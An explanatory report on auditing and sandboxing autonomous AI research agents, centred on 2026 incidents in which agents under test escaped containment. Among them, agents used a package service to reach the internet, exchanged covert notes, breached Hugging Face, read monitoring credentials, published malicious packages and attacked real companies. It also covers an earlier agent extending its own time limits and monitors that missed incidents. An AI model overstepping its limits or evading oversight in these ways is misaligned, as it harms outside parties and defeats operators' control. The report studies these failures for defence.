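# Auditing and Sandboxing Autonomous AI Agents in Research Settings

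## What autonomous research agents, sandboxes and audits are

An autonomous research agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it do research, such as writing code, running experiments or drafting a paper, without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines these agents as systems that carry out at least one stage of research and themselves decide what to do next within that stage. A chatbot that answers single questions for a scientist who does everything else does not qualify.

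AI companies, government testing institutes, universities and automated laboratories all run agents of this kind. Because nobody approves each step, operators confine the agent while it works and check what it did afterwards. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what an agent's code can read, change or contact. An audit is an evidence-based examination of the agent and the organisation that runs it, which measures them against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The two depend on each other, because an auditor can examine only what somebody recorded, and an operator's assurance that its sandbox works gives little reason for confidence until someone has checked it.

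### One agent, one run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it begins with instructions in ordinary English. *Scientist World* (2026), in which agents try to reproduce published research, tells the agent that "there is no human in the loop" and forbids it to ask for confirmation. On each turn, the agent reads the logs of the last job, assesses progress, edits the code, and then submits the next job. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent called Faraday plans experiments and interprets results. It hands the programming to a second agent, which has its own access to the computer but does not see Faraday's task instructions. A restriction that appears only in those instructions will therefore not reach the second agent unless Faraday passes it on.

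The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot do any of this work by itself. It relies on a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) calls the harness an "orchestration layer", and the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) lists tools, workflows and controls among the harness's parts. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next request, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or a limit stops it.

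Part of this loop usually runs outside the sandbox. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is one example. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox. Only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox, such as a command to list files, runs there, typically in a container (an isolated set of files and programs that shares the host machine's operating system). If a tester switches off the container's network, the harness can still reach the internet and the model's provider, and any web-search tool that bypasses the sandbox still works.

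Each stage of the loop gives the operator a place to set limits and leaves a different kind of record.

| Stage | Limits an operator can set | Evidence the stage can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | scope of the task, stated prohibitions | the exact text the model received |
| Model | refusals learned in training | messages, visible reasoning, tool calls |
| Harness | choice of tools, approval by a person, a cap on spending | each request and the decision on it |
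| Sandbox | time, memory, processor share, files, network | commands with start and end, output, changed files |
| Grading | grader and answers out of the agent's reach | the score and a copy of the work scored |

The limits in the first two rows work only to the extent that the model complies. *Infinity Machine* (2026) presents a research agent that can rewrite parts of its own harness, so it sets limits at a lower level of the system and calls for containment that "does not rely on the model's cooperation". Each agent runs in a fresh container that has no network access by default and never holds credentials or hidden test answers. Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox, and the system disregards the agent's own account of what it ran. The developers saw no escape attempts, which is reassuring about that agent's behaviour but is little evidence that the containment would have stopped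 one.

The basic record of an agent's run is the transcript, which holds the messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results. It can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. For example, if a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the end of the output and still report success. A transcript can also be too long to review in full. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a scientific agent whose runs last up to 12 hours and on average execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers, so an operator has to decide before the run what a reviewer will need to find. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to review a run. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce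 a run.

### An early case: the AI Scientist of 2024

Problems with limits that an agent can access appeared early. In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners presented a system that proposed machine-learning ideas, tested them and wrote up the results for less than $15 a paper. The system started from a small working experiment, and a coding assistant edited the code for up to five rounds of experiments per idea (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*). If an experiment crashed or timed out, the harness passed the error back to the coding assistant, which could repair the code and try again up to four times.

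When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, code it had written kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. In another, it saved so many copies of its work that they filled nearly a terabyte.

This behavior can be explained without a theory about the model's motives. The harness presented a time-out as a fault to repair, and the model could edit the code that set the limit, so lengthening the limit was one available repair. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system had "minimal direct sandboxing", and they recommend containers, caps on storage and no internet access apart from one database of scientific literature. A later retelling in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) places the episode in a "controlled sandbox". The 2024 account is preferable because it is closer to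 the event and less flattering to its authors. It also records a benefit of the loose arrangement that a tighter sandbox would partly lose. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and the system noticed and fixed the omission in every successful run.

The starting experiments of 2024 could be as small as a training run of a few minutes, whereas OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act without supervision for "hours, days, or even weeks". OpenAI adds that its earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, while the newer one often kept trying. Agents that work for longer can still do poor science. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems with no time limit, and all 105 submissions were incomplete or fell short of the standard the scientist had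 set. The agents' recurring faults included accepting thin checks of their own work and narrowing the task without permission.

### Four settings

**Training at an AI company.** During training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A gap in the environment matters more here than elsewhere because, if an agent scores well by going around a limit, training can reinforce that behaviour and the model carries it into later work. The company's computers also hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue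 voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI), operators following the practices should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

**Capability testing with safeguards switched off.** Most released models refuse some requests, and many sit behind filters that block dangerous output. These safeguards interfere with tests of the most a model can do. A model that refuses to attempt a cyber attack scores zero even if it could carry one out. Developers have to plan for what the model is able to do, because users may find ways around the refusals and a thief who had the weights could train the refusals away. ASD (2026) describes the aim of an OpenAI test in July 2026 as "to measure maximum cyber capability"; during that test, the models got into the systems of another company,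 Hugging Face.

Removing safeguards removes the protection listed in the model row of the table above. An agent that would have declined to attack a computer will now try, and only the harness, the sandbox and the people watching can keep it from reaching computers outside the test. This is why the three US agencies direct their practices especially at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators are to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Refusals distort the measurement, but a monitor that stops a run only when the agent leaves its assigned task hardly affects the score, so testers have no scientific reason to turn it off.

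A university that uses agents for scientific work often rents access to a model from a company. The university can confine the code that the agent runs, but it cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the company holds part of the record of each run. The university also has many users with different rights. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a shared platform for AI experiments of all kinds, which they built at Tampere University in Finland using requirements from three companies. The platform checks each user's role and project before it passes on a request, keeps the passwords for outside AI services on its own server, and logs approvals. It is a prototype, and its approvals for computing hardware are simulated. The software records who may use a machine but does not control any machine. Waseem and colleagues acknowledge that this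 tests the workflow but not its enforcement.

Their paper also distinguishes two meanings of "sandbox". A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company tries out a product under a public authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. The Tampere platform has access controls and logs but no supervising authority, so it is only a technical sandbox. A firm could also take part in a regulatory sandbox while running its agent on a computer with no confinement. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the technical kind.

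**Agents connected to laboratory instruments.** In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots perform them. Ding and colleagues cite a mobile robot that searched on its own through a ten-dimensional space of possible photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a chemical reaction. A physical experiment tests an agent's claims more rigorously than a program grading its own output, but an operator cannot undo a reaction the way they can delete a container and restore the files. A container also can't control what happens on the bench once the agent has permission to send commands to an instrument, so the limits that matter there are on which instruments, materials and temperatures the commands can specify. The US agencies list the unauthorised use of physical actuators (motors, valves and other moving parts) as an example of a loss of control. In 2024, Lu and colleagues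 warned that an agent with access to a robotic biology laboratory could produce something dangerous without its overseer intending it.

### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and investigations

People in this field use the word "audit" loosely. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the three activities named in its title under the label "external scrutiny". In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes red-teaming as a "time-bound evaluation of risks" and writes "audit/red-team" as though the two were one service. Auditing, evaluating and red-teaming overlap, but they are used to answer different questions, and an organisation that has paid for one should not get credit for the others.

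Suppose a testing institute limits every agent run to four hours. An evaluation measures the agent's performance on set tasks, such as how many it completes in that time. In a red-team exercise, people or other AI systems act as adversaries and look for a way past the limit. If a run lasts six hours, incident investigators reconstruct how that happened. An auditor checks whether the institute had a reason for choosing four hours, applied the limit to every run, tested it, and kept records that would reveal a six-hour run. The auditor may use evaluations, red-team reports and old investigations as evidence. The audit's conclusion is about the institute as much as the agent, so the institute can fail even if its agent is very capable or very safe.

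*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) points out that the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had never run it and relied on Sakana's own information. An audit that accepted the operator's summary in the same way would only appear to be independent.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that an AI system may produce different output under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. This problem arises less often in ordinary computer forensics. Investigators depend on what the operator preserved, so the October practices call for keeping the model's weights and the environment as far as an investigation needs them. Investigators also have to determine who, if anyone, told the agent to act. The US agencies reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions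 that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits the operator set. National Law Review explains that the agencies treat an action as instructed if an outsider planted text that steered the agent to take it. The damage from instructed and uninstructed actions may look identical, and the transcript may be the only way to tell them apart.

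## How test environments failed in 2026

By early October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had all acknowledged that agents under test had acted against computers or people outside the test. The tests measured hacking skill, and most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The operator tells the agent to attack, so everyone else's safety depends on keeping the attack inside that network.

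In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that different things failed in cases the press tended to treat as one story. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, other companies' tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose.

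### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the trouble, and a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Each run had its own container without direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the containers contact an internal package service, a shared store of software that could fetch material from outside.

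OpenAI intended the boundary to enclose only the container and the package service, but agents could reach everything the package service could contact, including the public internet. Their transitive reach, which is everything they could contact through the services their operator let them use, was far wider than their direct reach. Many runs also shared credentials for the service, so agents could read what agents in unrelated runs had left there.

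The first signs came from ordinary training, weeks before the July tests. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, on 8 May an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because the necessary documents were on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get them through the package service, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking for it. By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service, and around then an OpenAI team observed both the messages and the forbidden access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

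On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. They could see that agents were exchanging messages through the service and using it to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The matter did not come up again until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline and the people investigating the outage found the takeover. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

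The repair removed one flaw but left the package service connecting the containers to the outside world. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. The next day, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then got out through the package service.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials they had found exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

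OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the breach had ended, and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company.

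OpenAI calls the affair an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The damage at Hugging Face was unusual, but agents repeatedly reached the internet by the same route, the package service. By OpenAI's own dates, they did so in May, June and July, during both training and testing, and both before and after the rebuild.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's test environment failed without a breach of any technical barrier. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) in 122 runs with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. The agents were permitted to attack only the simulated networks, but no control on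 the connection enforced that limit.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action. This rate is a poor guide to the model's behavior elsewhere, because the sample is small and the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left accounts and materials in public with instructions for reuse, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that its own model picked up a credential left behind by another developer's agent. Agents in separate sandboxes could therefore share resources through the open internet, even without a common package service.

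In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. That was a good response time, but nobody had been watching the runs live for the previous three days. AISI says that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing firm Apollo Research, told Scientific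 American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

### Tests run with Irregular: Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI

After OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs. All three took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several AI companies. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

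Anthropic later corrected its count. While gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, staff found more runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed these runs because Anthropic did not have a complete list of which test runs had been able to reach the internet. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as severe. The final count is four incidents across seven runs. This can't be compared as a rate with AISI's 10 in 122, because the 481 million transcripts include many from runs that had nothing to do with hacking.

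The four incidents differed in what the agent did with the connection.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that it deleted records. In all four runs the model's visible reasoning acknowledged that the system was real, and the attack continued.
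- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript and found that it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
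- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.

No alarm went off in any of these cases. Anthropic started reading transcripts on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations the same day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could initially reach had noticed nothing.

OpenAI also had an incident in an Irregular test environment. It learned from Irregular on 29 July that one of its models had exploited a real website in a test that was meant to be offline. As before, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents at other companies had come from the same environment.

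Meta's account is much less detailed. Meta said in a statement, partly reproduced in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Mann first reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) but would not tell NPR (2026) what else the model had done. Google's case surfaced later. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) relays a news report that Google's model, Gemini, broke into three companies during a test, and that Google has confirmed it. Willison gives the date as May and names Irregular as the tester.

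In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stresses that the failure was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is accurate but does little to excuse Irregular. Nobody knew about the flaws in OpenAI's package service, whereas checking the network connection before the test would have shown that Irregular's environment was open to the internet. The developers could have made the same check. Anthropic concedes that validating every route to the internet, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have revealed the problem sooner. It also says it is approaching the repairs as though it were responsible. Because Irregular supplied four developers, errors in its environments caused incidents at all four.

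### The causes, sorted

| Case | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | Detection | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | container and internal package service | whatever the package service could contact | security alert six days after the breach ended | transitive reach, impossible tasks, slow escalation |
| AISI | attacks on the simulated networks only | the public internet | traffic alert three days after activity began | deliberate access without live monitoring, incomplete instructions, some faulty prompts |
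| Anthropic (four incidents) | no internet | the public internet | searches of old transcripts, up to seven months later | misconfiguration, reliance on written instructions |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | no internet | the public internet | notice from Irregular | misconfiguration |
| Meta and Google | isolated test | the public internet | — | misconfiguration (Meta's statement) |

Transitive reach, misconfiguration and deliberate access explain how the agents got online, but not why they didn't leave strangers' computers alone once connected. Impossible tasks and badly written instructions help explain that. Slow escalation helps explain why OpenAI's case grew so large.

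**Impossible tasks.** Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the set, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, although ExploitGym's developers had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they were allowed to reason. Agents presumably work longer on unsolvable tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

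The other cases partly fit the pattern. Two of the Claude models looked elsewhere when they could not reach the fictional target. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI also saw agents go out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Impossible tasks therefore make trouble more likely, but removing them would not have prevented all of it.

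Training can make the habit stronger. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more as training went on, especially when their intended tools did not work. Some were rewarded for tasks they completed this way. This correlation comes from a single training run and could have other explanations, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also suggests that training has this effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outsiders. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models.

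**Reliance on written instructions.** The prompts in Irregular's environments falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, but did not tell it to stay off the internet or specify which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt was more careful. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what the agents could do with their internet connection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet").

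Anthropic tested whether better wording would have stopped the attacks by rerunning its models from points within the original transcripts with altered text. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the text hinted that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had no meaningful effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results suggest that clearer instructions are worth having, though how much they help depends on the model.

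These reruns also changed Anthropic's explanation of its incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the behaviour to Claude's biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September assessment but still presents the incidents as Anthropic did in July, describing a model that simply believed the information its environment provided.

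Researchers disagree about how much the models are to blame. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Hobbhahn points out that the behaviour appeared at several developers, each with a strong commercial reason to train it away, which suggests that it is hard to remove. I think both are right, but about different incidents.

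Mitchell's point explains why the agents were attacking anything at all, and Hobbhahn's fits the reruns of Mythos 5, in which better information about the target changed little.

**Slow escalation.** Martin says of all the cases that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." This is true of AISI, where no monitor followed the runs live, and of Anthropic, which by its own account had mostly reviewed samples of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It is less true of OpenAI, where a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The responders traced the alert to the right evaluation, but no rule required them to stop the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the agents had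 a message board, or what it meant, although staff had seen it in May and again in June.

### What the missing safeguards excuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI stress that the models ran without the safeguards of released products, mainly the cyber filters. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness of a commercial product. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on a released model would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a separate filter for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. Both companies were testing their own products after the incidents, against attacks they already knew about. Still, the results are a fair reason not to infer from these incidents that an ordinary customer's agent is likely to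 break into companies.

The caveat is much less of an excuse for how the companies ran the tests. Anthropic itself said that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A month later it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that layer failed.

OpenAI says that the live monitoring system it now uses on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But when Anthropic ran a new monitor of this kind over the old transcripts, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

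The caveat also doesn't apply to the earliest events. The agent that first tried to get out through OpenAI's package service, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet, so nobody had a reason to switch off a cyber filter. The Claude models in the July disclosures still had their safety training, which did not stop them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that the arrangement behind the OpenAI breach also exists outside laboratories. Personal agents that run in separate sandboxes but have access to the same email, chat and documents share a channel much like the package service, and Green thinks this is all a self-spreading attack would need.

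## Isolating an agent's code and network access

Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that all 122 of AISI's runs in July 2026 took place inside virtual machines, but some agents still attacked outsiders over the live internet connection. A sandbox can isolate an agent's code while leaving its network access open, so an operator who calls one "secure" has to specify what it is secure against.

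AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools a model can call and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers the barrier between the agent's code and the computer that runs it. The network axis covers what the agent can contact, including the internet.

AISI released the toolkit with a protocol that helps a team choose and set up a level of isolation for its evaluation. A more capable model or higher stakes call for stronger isolation. AISI expects the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead to decide case by case. The toolkit lets them isolate the host with containers on one machine, containers that Kubernetes starts and stops across many machines, or full virtual machines for high-risk work.

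For example, an agent that looks up figures in a fixed table doesn't need to run code, and an operator who withholds that ability has little left to do on the other two axes. An agent that analyses a dataset has to run code but may not need a network, so a container with no connection might be enough. A container is a poor choice for testing whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, because the agent will deliberately attack the barrier.

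AISI admits that such choices are hard, because nobody can fully predict which tools a model will need or whether it will pursue goals its operator did not intend. When AISI released the toolkit, it worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes. The July agents' attacks belong to the network axis, which AISI had left open, and involved neither accidental damage nor attacks on the sandbox.

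### What separates the code from the host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the machine's memory, disks and network hardware. To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. If the kernel mishandles a call, a hostile program may be able to take over the whole machine. The types of host isolation differ mainly in which kernel receives the agent's calls.

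| Type | What separates the code from the host | What they still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | permissions of a user account | kernel, most files, network | almost none |
| Container | its own files and its own view of running programs | kernel | quick start, little extra memory |
| Container with a filtered system interface | the same, plus a filter or substitute kernel | a small part of the kernel | slower system calls, some software fails |
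| Small virtual machine | its own kernel on simulated hardware | processor, memory chips, the software that runs virtual machines | a second kernel to start and keep in memory |
| Dedicated computer | physical separation | whatever the operator connects to both | a whole machine, slow to reset |

Running an agent's code as an ordinary process gives almost no protection, because the code can do whatever the account that started it can do. Inspect offers this option as "local", which UK AISI's documentation labels "no sandbox".

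A container's system calls still go to the host's kernel, so an unpatched kernel weakens every container on the machine. Inspect checks that Docker, the software that runs the containers, is recent enough to have the features it needs, but it doesn't check whether the kernel is patched and leaves security updates to the operator. UK AISI advises operators not to rely on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain administrator rights there. Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford have built a benchmark that tests whether models can escape containers with known weaknesses.

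An operator can expose less of the kernel by using a filter to block system calls that the task doesn't need. Another option is a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles most calls itself, and passes only a few to the real kernel. Some scientific software stops working when a call it relies on is unavailable, and programs that handle many small files tend to run more slowly under a substitute kernel.

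A full virtual machine simulates a whole computer, including devices that the agent will never use. A small virtual machine has its own kernel but simulates only a handful of devices, so it starts faster, uses less memory, and leaves the agent less code to attack. An agent that takes over the small machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones.

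Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI had set to attack its own defences found flaws that let them escape their virtual machines. Agents also exchanged messages through shared processor hardware, without using a network. Giving each agent its own computer closes that channel, and an agent that takes over its computer controls only that computer, provided the operator has not connected it to anything else.

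The strictest arrangement is a computer with no outside connection. Inspect can run on one if the operator first loads the container images (the templates from which containers start) and some helper programs. If an image is missing, Inspect stops before the first run. However, a university that rents a model over the internet needs a connection to the supplier, so only organisations that hold a model's weights can disconnect completely.

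Start-up time and memory matter most when runs are short and numerous, as in training. UK AISI warns that even containers can use a lot of memory and processor time. By default, Inspect runs at most two Docker sandboxes per processor, and evaluations can fail if an operator runs more than the machine can handle.

A virtual machine's start-up time matters little in a long test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the median run of one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours. One extra minute to start a virtual machine would have lengthened that run by about 0.1%. An escape would also do the most damage in long hacking tests, so start-up time is a weak reason to use plain containers for them.

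### Keeping one run from affecting the next

Resource limits cap the processor time, memory, disk space and running time that an agent can use. UK AISI's example configuration allows a container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. These caps protect other users of the machine. A cap on disk space would also have stopped the AI Scientist of 2024 long before its saved copies filled nearly a terabyte. A cap works only if the agent can't edit it, so the operator has to set it outside the sandbox.

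The easiest way to give an agent data is to share a folder from the host. If the agent can write to that folder, it may be able to change the settings of later runs and give them more access than the operator intended. Inspect therefore blocks shared folders that a Docker sandbox could write to, unless the operator explicitly overrides this. The operator can instead share the folder as read-only or copy the files into the sandbox. The check covers only shared folders and files. UK AISI warns that a container that controls Docker itself or has direct access to the host's devices can still give an agent a way into the host.

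Inspect also creates a new sandbox for each test item and deletes it afterwards, so software or files that one agent leaves there never reach the next. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the operator has to copy the changed files first or use Inspect's option to keep the environment. Single-use environments don't clear storage outside the sandbox. OpenAI gave every run its own container, yet agents left notes for each other for weeks because the package service persisted between runs.

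A new sandbox starts from an image, and the image's publisher can change what its name and version label refer to. Two runs with identical settings may therefore start from different software. An operator can prevent this by specifying the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, but then has to update the digest by hand to receive security fixes.

### Controlling what the agent can contact

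The safest starting point for network access is to block all traffic and then allow only what the task needs. Inspect turns off the network in Docker containers when an operator supplies no configuration. But an operator's own configuration replaces Inspect's entirely, including the line that turns off the network, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default. An operator who writes a new file just to raise the memory limit can therefore give the agent internet access unintentionally.

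Many tests need several computers, such as an attacker's machine and its target, but no internet access. Docker can join these in an internal network with no outside connection. If the agent needs something from outside, the operator can choose among several arrangements that are narrower than full internet access.

An allowlist lists the destinations the agent may contact. It controls where traffic goes but not what it contains, so the agent can send anything it has to a permitted site that accepts uploads.

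A monitored gateway is a computer that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. It can enforce the allowlist and examine the traffic. OpenAI's current controls, for instance, check traffic for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual volumes. A gateway is useful only if the agent has no other way out. Some operators only set an option that directs programs' traffic through the gateway, which a program can ignore.

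TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scoring scheme that makes this distinction by rating each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A layer gets 1 if it works only when the program cooperates, 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. Structural limits get 4, and a computer with no network hardware would presumably qualify.

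The column argues that the OpenAI breach would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and that buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Coder's chief executive has a business interest in the subject, but the complaint about buyers is fair. A single score per layer would still miss the common case where a strong control isn't running.

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, documents that its agent runs without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because the job lacks the necessary privileges. The job's log then shows a warning, but the network rules no longer apply. GitLab has since added a setting that makes the job fail instead. This setting doesn't guarantee sandboxing for projects that supply their own container images, because the platform looks for the sandbox program inside an image that the project controls.

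GitLab advises customers to run a job that tests the rules from inside the sandbox and prints the result. An operator of research agents could do this at the start of every run by trying to contact a forbidden address and stopping the run if the attempt succeeds. This would catch a configuration that leaves the internet open, but not a route through a permitted service.

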